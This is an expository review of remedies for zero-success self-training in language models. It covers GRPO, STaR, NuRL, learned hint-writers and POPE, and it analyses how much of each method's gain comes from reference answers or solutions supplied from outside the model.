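# Remedies for Zero-Success Self-Training and Where Their Supervision Comes From

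## The zero-success problem and what counts as stronger supervision

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs, selected or weighted by some measure of success. It has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where software can check results and nobody has to write out the reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model never succeeds at a task, it has no successful attempts to learn from, so practising that task does not improve it, however long the run lasts.

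Researchers have proposed many ways around this problem. Some show the model an answer or the start of a human-written solution. Others add easier problems or give credit for intermediate steps, and a few use only the model and a checker. The difference matters because help from a source that can already do the task is available only for tasks that people or existing models can do. Anyone who hopes to train a model beyond those tasks needs to know which remedies depend on such help and how much of their gain comes from it.

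### The loop and where it stalls

All self-training repeats the same loop of sampling attempts, checking them, and training on those that passed. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the verifier decides whether it succeeded. In the simplest case, the verifier returns an outcome reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure regardless of the steps in between.

The loop comes in two main versions. Expert iteration uses extra computation to produce better outputs than the model gives directly, for example by sampling a hundred attempts and keeping the good ones, and then trains the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards updates the model slightly after each batch of attempts, then samples again. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) puts both in one framework, where the target is the model's own behaviour given that it succeeded. REINFORCE,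 the classic reinforcement learning algorithm, is the special case that resamples after every step towards that target. If no attempt succeeds, there is no target, so both versions stall on the same tasks.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of $n$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at one task $x$ and gives each a reward $r_i$. Each attempt then gets a weight, its advantage, which Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write as the reward minus the group mean:

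$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

In its basic form, the update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along $\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to attempt $y_i$. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is $1 - 1/8 = 7/8$ and each failure's is $-1/8$, so the success becomes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage $0 - 0 = 0$ and the sum zero.

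Many implementations also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The division raises the weight of a lone success in eight attempts from 7/8 to about 2.6, but if all eight fail, the advantage is zero divided by the small constant, which is still zero. A bigger batch doesn't help either, because other tasks add their own terms to the update and leave this task's term at zero. Those terms do change parameters that all tasks share, so a model might get better at one problem by practising others, but that transfer has to be tested.

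In practice, the failure is very easy to miss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from real training runs, describes a first serious attempt in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps even though there was no bug. The task was beyond the model, and every answer in every group was wrong.

This problem affects other algorithms besides GRPO. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) shows that the expected improvement from one update is at most some factor times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question, so the bound goes to 0 as $p$ does. The bound needs an assumption about correlations between steps, and it covers several common algorithms, including PPO, which compares rewards with a learned estimate of expected reward instead of a group mean. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this dependence on average by giving rare successes more weight,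 but it still needs at least one success. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the same point with information theory. The result of one attempt carries $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%.

Training systems therefore often discard all-fail groups to save computation. Zhu and colleagues use only the model's own attempts to improve training. When one or two attempts in eight succeed, they restart new attempts from the opening of a successful one, which brings the success rate closer to 50% and speeds up training. Groups with no successes provide no such opening, so Zhu and colleagues discard them too.

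### Zero is a measurement

Whether a task counts as zero-success depends on how often someone tried. The usual yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. For a fixed success rate $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Plugging a measured success rate into that formula gives an answer that is too low on average, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gives an unbiased estimate. Draw $n \ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

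$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes independent attempts and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$. When $c = 0$, the estimate is exactly zero for every $k$ up to $n$ and includes no measure of uncertainty. *LatentRevise* (2026) accounts for this by defining a "zero-hit" prompt only relative to the current rollout budget.

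A zero-success task is one on which no sampled attempt succeeds within a stated budget, for example 0 of 128. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^{128} = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 2.3\%$. Reinforcement learning can work with a model that succeeds once in fifty tries. The table shows what to expect at different true success rates, first when screening with 128 attempts and then when training with groups of eight.

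| True success rate | Chance of 0 successes in 128 | Chance that a group of 8 contains a success | Average number of groups until one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 1% | 28% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

A task with a success rate of 0.1% will nearly always look impossible, and 99.2% of its training groups will contain no successes. But a training run that returns to the task a few hundred times will probably produce a success, which it can then reinforce.

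This happened in one of the main experiments on the subject. Qu and colleagues collected hard mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, had failed all 128 attempts. When they tested the same model on the set again, it solved 0.57% of single attempts and had a pass@16 of 7.42%. A model with a true success rate of 0.57% on a problem will fail all 128 attempts about half the time, so this discrepancy is expected when problems are selected because the model happened to fail on them. Plain reinforcement learning on these problems, with no other help, then raised the single-attempt rate to 13.55%. Any remedy for "unsolvable" problems therefore has to beat 13.55%, rather than the starting rate of 0.57%.

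Token limits produce another kind of false zero, because an attempt that hits the limit before stating an answer counts as a failure however good its reasoning. In *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026), a model trained on bit-manipulation puzzles failed 62 of them, and in 30 of those cases it ran out of context, at about 7,500 tokens, before printing its answer. Truncated reasoning can even lead to worse results than no explicit reasoning. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, on half its usual token budget, scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 53% when it answered without explicit reasoning.

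Some problems look hard only because the token limit cuts attempts short, so Qu and colleagues allowed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens when they screened for hard problems. They add that such problems usually cause no difficulty in training, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning. When a paper screens with a tight limit and then reports that its method "unlocked" hard problems, most of those problems may have looked hard only because of the limit.

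### Exploring more does not fix it

If the model never produces a correct attempt, one possible remedy is to make it explore more widely. Qu and colleagues tried three standard reinforcement learning methods for doing this on their hard set with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. With the bonus, the share of problems with no correct attempt in eight stayed close to that of plain training, while the model's randomness rose sharply early in the run and stayed high. Looser clipping relaxes the cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that a rare success has more effect. This also increased randomness and solved no more problems than the bonus did. Qu and colleagues attribute these results to rare successes containing some tokens the model gives low probability, so that a step or two of training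 can't shift enough probability onto the whole sequence. The update mostly makes the model's usual responses less likely without making the successful one likely enough.

The third tool was to optimise pass@k directly, so that the model gets credit for a group if any attempt in it succeeds. Its failure follows from how it weights attempts. In the version they used, a correct attempt gets weight $k/n$, and a failed attempt gets $k/n$ times the estimated chance that $k-1$ of the other attempts include a success. When nothing succeeds, that chance is zero and so is every weight, as in GRPO. When one attempt in eight succeeds, each failed attempt gets 3/7 of the successful attempt's weight at $k=4$. At $k=8$ all eight attempts get the same weight, which leaves no contrast between success and failure to train on. In the experiment, raising $k$ made results steadily worse.

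*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found the same with a related objective, which rewards at least one success among N attempts. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this, and its success rate stayed at zero throughout training. The objective also failed on an easier graph, with five branches of five nodes, which plain reinforcement learning could solve. The outputs there decayed into repeated characters when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. Prakash and Buvanesh believe a major reason was that this objective produces very large updates against failed attempts when nearly every attempt fails.

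These are two small models, and Qu and colleagues report that their runs were very sensitive to the clipping threshold, so a better-tuned bonus might do somewhat better. But I doubt tuning would help much. When every attempt fails, an entropy bonus still changes the model, but only by making it more random, and random variation in single tokens is a poor way to find a solution thousands of tokens long.

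### What counts as stronger supervision

The remaining option is to bring in information. Stronger supervision means information about how to do a task, or what its answer is, from a source that can do the task when the model in training cannot. The source may be a person or a more capable model. The information may be a reference answer (the known final answer without the reasoning) or a reference solution (a worked solution). Privileged information is any information available in training but absent at test time, and it is called a hint when it is in the model's prompt.

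Verifiers complicate the picture, because some of them contain the work of someone who solved the task and others do not.

| Verifier | What it decides | What each new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | whether the final answer matches | a reference answer, so someone must have solved the problem |
| Test suite | whether a program behaves correctly | tests, whose expected outputs often come from a working program |
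| Proof checker | whether every step follows logically | a formal statement of what to prove |
| Rules of a game | who won | nothing |
| Judge | whether a person or model finds the attempt good | criteria, and a judge able to apply them |

Unlike judges, exact checkers make no mistakes about the thing they check. The errors of weak judges are a separate problem. Even an almost perfect answer checker gives full marks to a lucky guess. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), when models continued from short, correctly ended attempts at hard problems, the continuations passed as little as 74% of the time on average.

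The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels by how much continuing human work they need. The lowest level includes answer keys and task-specific tests. Scoring may be automatic, but every new task still needs a new target. The higher levels are, in order, reusable judges; rewards from the model's own confidence or from events in an environment; tasks that the system generates for itself; and a loop in which all of these develop together. This ranking is useful, but it tracks human labour, which is different from stronger supervision. A solution copied from a larger model, for example, requires no human labour but still comes from a source that can do the task.

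The survey also covers agreement rewards, which are given when the model's answer matches most of its other attempts. They require no outside source of supervision. On a zero-success task, though, every sampled answer is wrong, so the reward goes to the most common wrong answer.

The same reference answer can be used in two very different ways, and the rest of the discussion depends on the difference. If it is used only to mark attempts right or wrong, it gives the model at most one bit per attempt, a limit stated in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). On this basis, *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems takes in at most 320,000 bits, whereas the information available from imitating written solutions grows with every token.

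An answer placed in the prompt becomes a hint, because the model can reason backwards from it. If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, showing the answer gives the model about 10 bits of information before it writes anything. Marking a blind guess right or wrong gives about 0.01 bits on average, and GRPO uses none of that if every guess in a group is wrong. The description "the method uses only final answers" can therefore refer to two very different kinds of training.

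### Four questions for every remedy

1. What was added? The inventory should cover everything that reached the model in training beyond its own attempts and their marks, including the choice of problems.
2. Who made it, and could the current model have made it? A hint that the model wrote for itself may still derive from a solution that it could not have written.
3. Does it exist for tasks nobody can solve? Reference solutions do not. Formal statements and the rules of games do.
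4. What is left of the gain when it is removed or replaced by a dummy? Extra attempts and longer prompts can raise scores on their own, so the fair comparison keeps them and takes away only the information.

In Xia and colleagues' method, when a group of attempts all fail, a second model, the hinter, writes a hint, and the model in training tries again with that hint in its prompt. The hinter starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is roughly the same size as the models it helps. It learns to prefer hints that the other model could almost have done without, such as "Try factoring the left-hand side" rather than the factors themselves. Although the hinter is a peer in size, it also reads a reference solution from the dataset, so its advice draws on a source that has already solved the problem. An open problem would have no such solution. Running the same hinter without the solution, or with the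 solution to a different problem, would show how much the solution contributes.

However, every language model in these experiments has already learned a great deal from pretraining on human text. Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on a set of grade-school word problems by reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already. Thinking Machines ran some of its experiments on Meta's Llama instead of Qwen because Qwen's pretraining included data chosen to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning taught. The four questions can only measure what a remedy adds to pretraining, and a result on one family of models may not carry over to another.

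## Showing the model the correct answer: STaR and NuRL

When a model never solves a task, the smallest hint one can add is the final answer. Many datasets already include it because the verifier needs it to check the model's work, so the hint requires no extra data. The model then has to explain the answer, which is often easier than finding it.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced this method with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They call the reasoning written before an answer a rationale. One round of training works like this:

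1. The model reads about ten worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If it doesn't match, the model sees the question again with the correct answer marked and writes a new rationale. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it goes into the training set without the mark, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
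5. The original GPT-J trains on the combined set, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Without steps 3 and 4, STaR is ordinary expert iteration. It rationalizes a problem after a single failed attempt, so many of the problems it failed were probably not zero-success tasks, meaning tasks the model fails in all 128 of 128 attempts.

The gain from rationalization varied a lot between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, accuracy was 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-J trained to give answers with no reasoning scored 60.0%, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from the ordinary loop. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, though the second run had ten extra rounds. Rationalization supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems,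 or about 37 of 7,473, so knowing the final number evidently did little to help a model that couldn't work out the steps.

The effect was largest on addition written out digit by digit. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums started below 1%, and one round with rationalization raised it to 32%. Without rationalization, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. In this task the answer contains much of the working, because the written steps build up the sum one digit at a time.

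### Fitting a rationale to the answer

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and gives away a third of the rest. How many are left? The model takes a third of all 48 rolls, which is 16, and answers 48 − 30 − 16 = 2. The correct answer is 12. Once the model is shown this answer, it can look for steps that lead to it. A third of the 18 unsold rolls is 6, and 18 − 6 = 12, so the model can infer that "the rest" means the unsold rolls. It can then use the same reasoning on other problems.

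But another rationale also ends in 12: "The 4 trays hold 48 rolls, and 48 ÷ 4 = 12, so 12 are left." The arithmetic is correct but has nothing to do with the question. STaR would keep either rationale, because it checks only the final answer. If a bakery sold 40 rolls from 5 trays of 20, a model that learned the second method would answer that 20 are left instead of 60.

In terms of probability, the model normally draws a rationale $r$ for question $x$ from $p(r \mid x)$. Showing it the answer $y$ should ideally change this to

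$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If the model reaches $y$ unaided once in 1,000 attempts, conditioning on $y$ makes rationales that lead to it up to 1,000 times as likely. *RAVR* (2025) develops this idea and proves that conditioning on the answer raises the expected usefulness of the sampled reasoning. However, a model with the answer in its prompt only approximates the formula. It can write a rationale that doesn't support $y$ and then state $y$ anyway.

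Zelikman and colleagues saw this when they included some prompts with marked answers in the training data. One question asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at airports, but concluded with the marked answer, "train station".

STaR also reports two limits. First, the starting model must beat chance when given a few worked examples. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. Second, tasks with answers that are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor rationales, because a bad argument often ends in the right answer.

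*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the harm from training on reasoning written to reach a known answer. One model wrote reasoning for the same problems twice, first without the answer and then with it and a request to reach it. The same filter removed reasoning with wrong final answers from both sets. Qwen3-8B trained on the second set scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and 27.2 points lower on problems from AIME, a harder contest. Further tests showed that the harm came from the request to argue towards the answer rather than from seeing it.

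Telling the model to ignore the answer may not help either. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that instructions of this kind tied the reasoning more closely to the answer.

These results come from problems where the model could also succeed without seeing the answer. On a zero-success task, the model has no such solutions to train on, so a flawed rationale may still be better than nothing. For problems that a modern model solves occasionally, more attempts seem better than showing it the answer. With GPT-J, however, Zelikman and colleagues found that more varied sampling produced more correct answers from faulty reasoning, and the trained models got worse.

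### NuRL: turning the answer into a hint

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method that keeps the answer out of the prompt while the model solves a problem. Before hint training starts, the model sees each question with its answer. It explains why the answer is correct, then condenses the explanation into a short hint about the main idea, under instructions to leave out the steps and the answer.

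NuRL first trains the model with plain GRPO until scores stop rising. After that, whenever all attempts at a problem fail, NuRL adds the hint and the model tries again. One attempt in the new group still goes without the hint, which makes it less likely that every attempt succeeds. If they all did, GRPO would have nothing to compare.

Restricting hints to failed problems was important. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored 56.9% on MATH-500 with plain GRPO, which uses no hints, and 58.0% with NuRL. When every problem came with a hint, it scored about 53%.

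Chen and colleagues also compared these general hints with the first quarter of a solution (Qu and colleagues' POPE also starts from part of a solution), a full explanation, and the answer itself. Accuracy fell as the hint revealed more. When the prompt included the answer, the model learned to copy it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case from a simulation. A model trained with the full solution always visible fell to 1%, the level of chance, when the solution was removed.

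Even a general hint can reveal a lot. In one of NuRL's examples, the question is how much heat the electrolysis of water can absorb at most, and the options are 237, 286, 163 and 49 kJ. The model's own hint is to take the difference between the energy needed to break up water and the useful energy available. Since 286 − 237 = 49, a test-taker could get the answer from the options while knowing very little chemistry.

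### Self-written and teacher-written hints

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with hints from o4-mini, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Two other groups ran similar comparisons, but let the model writing the hints read a full reference solution. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 as the teacher and 4,500 problems that the student model had never solved in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, used a larger Qwen model as the teacher. The table gives average accuracy without hints at test time. It covers only hints that were fixed before the hinted training began, and the figures for Liao and colleagues are averages over three levels of hint detail.

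| Experiment | Hint-writer reads | No hints | Own hints | Teacher's hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | answer | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, OctoThinker-3B | answer | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | answer | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | full solution | 54.1% | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | full solution | 47.6% | 48.1% | 48.8% |

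The teacher's hints are better in every row, but by more than one point only for the two weakest models, which had to write their own hints from the answer alone. A likely explanation is that a full solution already contains most of what a teacher would add. The table can't establish this, because the models and problems also differ across rows.

When the model rewrites its hints as it improves, the scores with self-written hints rise to 56.7% for Liao and colleagues and 50.2% for Wang and colleagues, above the scores with teacher-written hints. But neither group let the teacher update its hints, so these results support updating the hints more than having the model write them. Liao and colleagues also limited answers to 2,048 tokens in this experiment. The untrained model scores 53.3% under that limit and 65.8% with 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

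The most striking results are for pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 67.2% before training, about 64% after GRPO, 69.7% after NuRL with hints the model wrote itself, and 95.2% after NuRL with the teacher's hints. Chen and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that NuRL raises the limit of what the model can solve.

I'm sceptical, because GPQA questions normally have four options, and a model guessing at random would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the tests kept those options, a score of 64% means that the GRPO model kept repeating the same wrong choices, and 95.2% may only reflect more varied choices. Single-attempt accuracy fits this reading. It was 28.0% with GRPO, 28.3% with the model's own hints and 28.4% with the teacher's, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MATH-500, where guessing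 rarely works, neither GRPO nor NuRL raised pass@1024, though the untrained model already scored 96.4% and had little room to improve.

Yes-or-no questions make the problem even clearer, because a hint that casts doubt on one answer gives away the other. In *MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B reads the correct answer and a smaller model's failed attempts before writing a hint. In one of the paper's examples, the smaller model answered "no" four times to a question about sets of real numbers. After a hint that questioned its assumption, three of four new attempts correctly answered "yes".

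### Learned hint-writers

A hint can produce many successes in training and still teach nothing that works without it. To steer their hint-writer away from such hints, Xia and colleagues measure how much each success depended on the hint. For a correct attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ with hint $h$, they define hint reliance as

$$\rho = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q+h) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)$$

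This is close to zero if the model would have been about as likely to write the same attempt without the hint. If $\rho_c$ is the average over correct attempts, and $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint, then Xia and colleagues prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

The hint-writer's reward multiplies the chance that a group of hinted attempts contains both successes and failures by a factor that shrinks as reliance on the hints grows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 42.7% with a hint-writer trained on the first factor alone, and 44.2% with both factors. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, at 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. Each training step with the hint-writer took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with plain GRPO, so the advantage might be smaller if both had equal computing time.

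The inequality also implies that $\rho_c$ is at least $\log(p_h/p)$, which is a problem for zero-success tasks. A hint that raises the success rate to 1 in 2 has a reliance of at least 1.6 if the model starts at 1 in 10, but at least 6.2 if it starts at 1 in 1,000, however well written the hint is. Any hint that works well on a problem far beyond the model must therefore have high reliance, so penalising reliance favours hints that barely work. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, which softens the penalty, but the inequality no longer applies to the resulting number.

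The two published examples show the trade-off. Hints trained with the reliance penalty led to success in 13% of attempts, compared with 38% and 50% for hints trained without it. One of the low-reliance hints, for a trapezoid problem whose answer is 25, describes the result as "just above 25", despite a rule against leaking answers.

Wang and colleagues train a single model both to write hints from reference solutions and to solve problems. They found that hinted attempts could dominate training. With a fixed weight on those attempts, Qwen3-8B scored 45.0%, below the 47.6% from GRPO with no hints. Reducing the weight as the model began to solve more problems unaided raised the score to 53.8%. The same method reached 50.2% when the model was not trained to write better hints.

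### Is this self-improvement?

In STaR, and in NuRL with self-written hints, the model writes all the reasoning it learns from, but the correct answers come from elsewhere. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as a model improving itself, and Chen and colleagues say that self-written hints don't rely on external models. Both descriptions are true only of the writing. Chen and colleagues' dataset had no separate answer key, so they took answers from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the problems where o4-mini's majority answer agreed. Two much stronger models had therefore answered every training problem before Llama-3.2-3B wrote any hints.

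Training depends heavily on those answers being correct. If the key for the bakery problem had wrongly listed 2, the model's first attempt would have passed, and its misreading of "the rest" would have gone into the training set. Rationalization can't catch such an error because it treats any answer it receives as correct.

The published comparisons don't measure this dependence on the correct answer, because every version they test uses it. STaR marks the model's answers against the key even when rationalization is off, and all four kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues tested are derived from the answer.

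The correct choice among five options gives the model at most 2.3 bits of information, and the model has to supply the rest of a useful rationale from what it already knows. The answer also doesn't have to come from someone who can do the task. A programmer can multiply two large primes and ask a model to find the factors, and a weather station can record whether a forecast came true. Rationalization could use such answers even when no person or model could work them out, as long as the model can explain them soundly. An open mathematical conjecture, however, has no recorded answer to show the model.

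## Starting from part of a reference solution: POPE

A final answer doesn't show the model how to reach it. Many datasets also include a reference solution, and its opening lines can be enough to help a stuck model make progress. In January 2026, Qu and colleagues introduced Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which puts the opening of the solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue. "On-policy" means that the model trains only on text it has sampled itself, so it never has to imitate the reference solution directly.

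### Why a head start helps

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about once in 170,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first seven steps, the success rate rises to $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. When GRPO samples attempts in groups of eight, about one group in five then contains a success, compared with one in 21,000 without the seven steps.

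*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $\delta$, and the solution splits into two parts that the model gets right with probability about $\sqrt{\delta}$ each. The model needs roughly $1/\delta$ attempts to succeed once unaided, but only about $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ when the prompt includes the first part. For the ten-step problem split in the middle, that is about 410 attempts instead of 170,000.

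The theorem assumes that the model could have written the first part itself, here about once in 410 tries. But to find out which of 410 beginnings was right, it would have to try about 410 continuations of each, which is again roughly 170,000 in total. The reference solution makes this search unnecessary by supplying a beginning that is known to work.

The proof also counts a success on the hinted problem directly towards the original one, but a real model might only learn to finish solutions that someone else has started. In the ten-step example, suppose that training with seven steps given raises the model's success on each of the last three to 90%. It then solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^7 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.016%. That is 27 times as often as before, but still only once in about 6,300 attempts.

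An older idea in reinforcement learning deals with this by gradually moving the starting point back. Given six steps instead of seven, the model now succeeds $0.3 \times 0.9^3$, or 22%, of the time, which is often enough to learn the seventh step. Training can then start from five steps, then four, until the model needs no help. This suits games and simulations, where a program can load a saved state from partway through a recorded success. R3, a 2024 method that Li and colleagues mention, applies the idea to language models by giving them the earlier steps of human solutions. POPE keeps one fixed starting point per problem, so it needs another way to get from the guided problem to the original.

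### How POPE works

1. Qu and colleagues started from their set of hard problems, on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts.
2. They cut each reference solution at evenly spaced points and let the model continue from each one. They kept the shortest opening, or prefix, from which it succeeded at least once. If no prefix worked, they picked a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
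3. The guided version of a problem contains this prefix and an instruction to study it, work out which steps it covers, and continue from where it stops.
4. The model trains with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions. The reward depends only on the final answer.

The unguided half gives the model a chance to apply, without help, what it has learned. Once it succeeds there, ordinary reinforcement learning can take over.

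Keeping the prefix short matters. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, reports that when the model was given the first quarter of every solution, the share of unsolved problems fell no faster than with plain reinforcement learning. Prefixes of random length did better, and the shortest workable prefixes did best overall. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy with NuRL fell as hints revealed more.

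### How much the guidance added

The table gives pass@1 / pass@16 scores, in percent, from Qu and colleagues. No model received guidance during these tests. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Plain RL on hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
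| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Plain RL, with 256 easier problems added | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| POPE, with 256 easier problems added | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning on whole reference solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes plus the model's own endings | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |

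Qu and colleagues' headline result is that POPE reaches 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16 on AIME 2025, against 48% and 77% for the untrained model. The POPE scores come from the run with 256 easier problems added. The same run without guidance scored 57.2% and 82.5%, so guidance accounts for 1.6 of the 10.6 points gained in pass@1, or about half a question on the 30-question contest.

The evidence for guidance is stronger on the hard problems themselves, where it raised pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5%. Pass@1 rose by only two points, so guidance mostly helped the model solve more problems at least once in 16 attempts, without making it reliable on them. The model also trained on these problems and may have memorised some of the answers. It did not train on the HMMT problems, where guidance added 6.8 points to pass@1 when the training set contained only hard problems and about one point when it also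 included easier ones. Guidance raised HMMT pass@16 by about four points in both cases.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model built for long mathematical reasoning. As hints, they put the first half of each solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in the prompt for 100 training steps, then the first quarter for another 1,900. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Training on the same problems without hints reached 60.4%, so the hints contributed about 2.8 of the 10.1 points gained. The model trained with hints also improved faster, passing within 1,100 steps the score that the model trained without them reached after 2,000.

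Longer hints were again not better. When Li and colleagues kept the first half of the solution in the prompt for all 2,000 steps, the average was 60.3%, no higher than without hints. The shorter hints that worked well barely changed the difficulty. Of about 26,000 problems, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 without a hint, on 3,155 with the first quarter of the solution, and on 143 with the first half. Most of the problems were therefore not zero-success tasks even without a hint, and some of the benefit probably came from problems the model could already solve sometimes.

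### Why the skill carries over

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap between guided and unguided attempts. Models trained for long reasoning rarely just continue a partial solution. They restate it, check it, and sometimes go back and try another approach. A guided attempt therefore passes through stages that the model could also reach without help, and a success teaches the model how to continue from them. An unguided attempt then only has to get near one of those stages.

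To test this, they changed the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more of the guided problems, but its pass@32 on the unguided versions was lower than with the normal instruction.

In one published example, the task is to bound a sum over numbers arranged in a circle. When it later worked unaided, the model trained with the normal instruction looked for extreme cases, as the reference solution does, but never found that solution's sequence of numbers. The model trained with the modified instruction instead made all the numbers equal and used standard inequalities.

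The experiment supports the overlap explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, which is that the model learns to write parts of the reference solution in its own words. POPE never trains on the prefix in the prompt, but it can still teach this when the model restates the prefix in its reply. The model sampled that restatement, so training makes it more likely when the final answer is correct. Forbidding restatement would prevent this learning, which would also reduce transfer.

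Some results suggest that the model learns more than a paraphrase. In the earlier version of the work, POPE also beat plain reinforcement learning on hard problems that the model had not trained on. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a model trained only on problems with a prefix still improved on the same problems without one, often using strategies that differed from those in the prefix. The paper named this effect back-generalization.

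### When it may not carry over

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Context GRPO* that such transfer is partly luck, because guided training improves success on a prompt that the model will never see in use. They construct a toy case in which the best policy for the guided prompt is useless without guidance. In their experiments with 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, methods that train on guided prompts did worse than plain GRPO.

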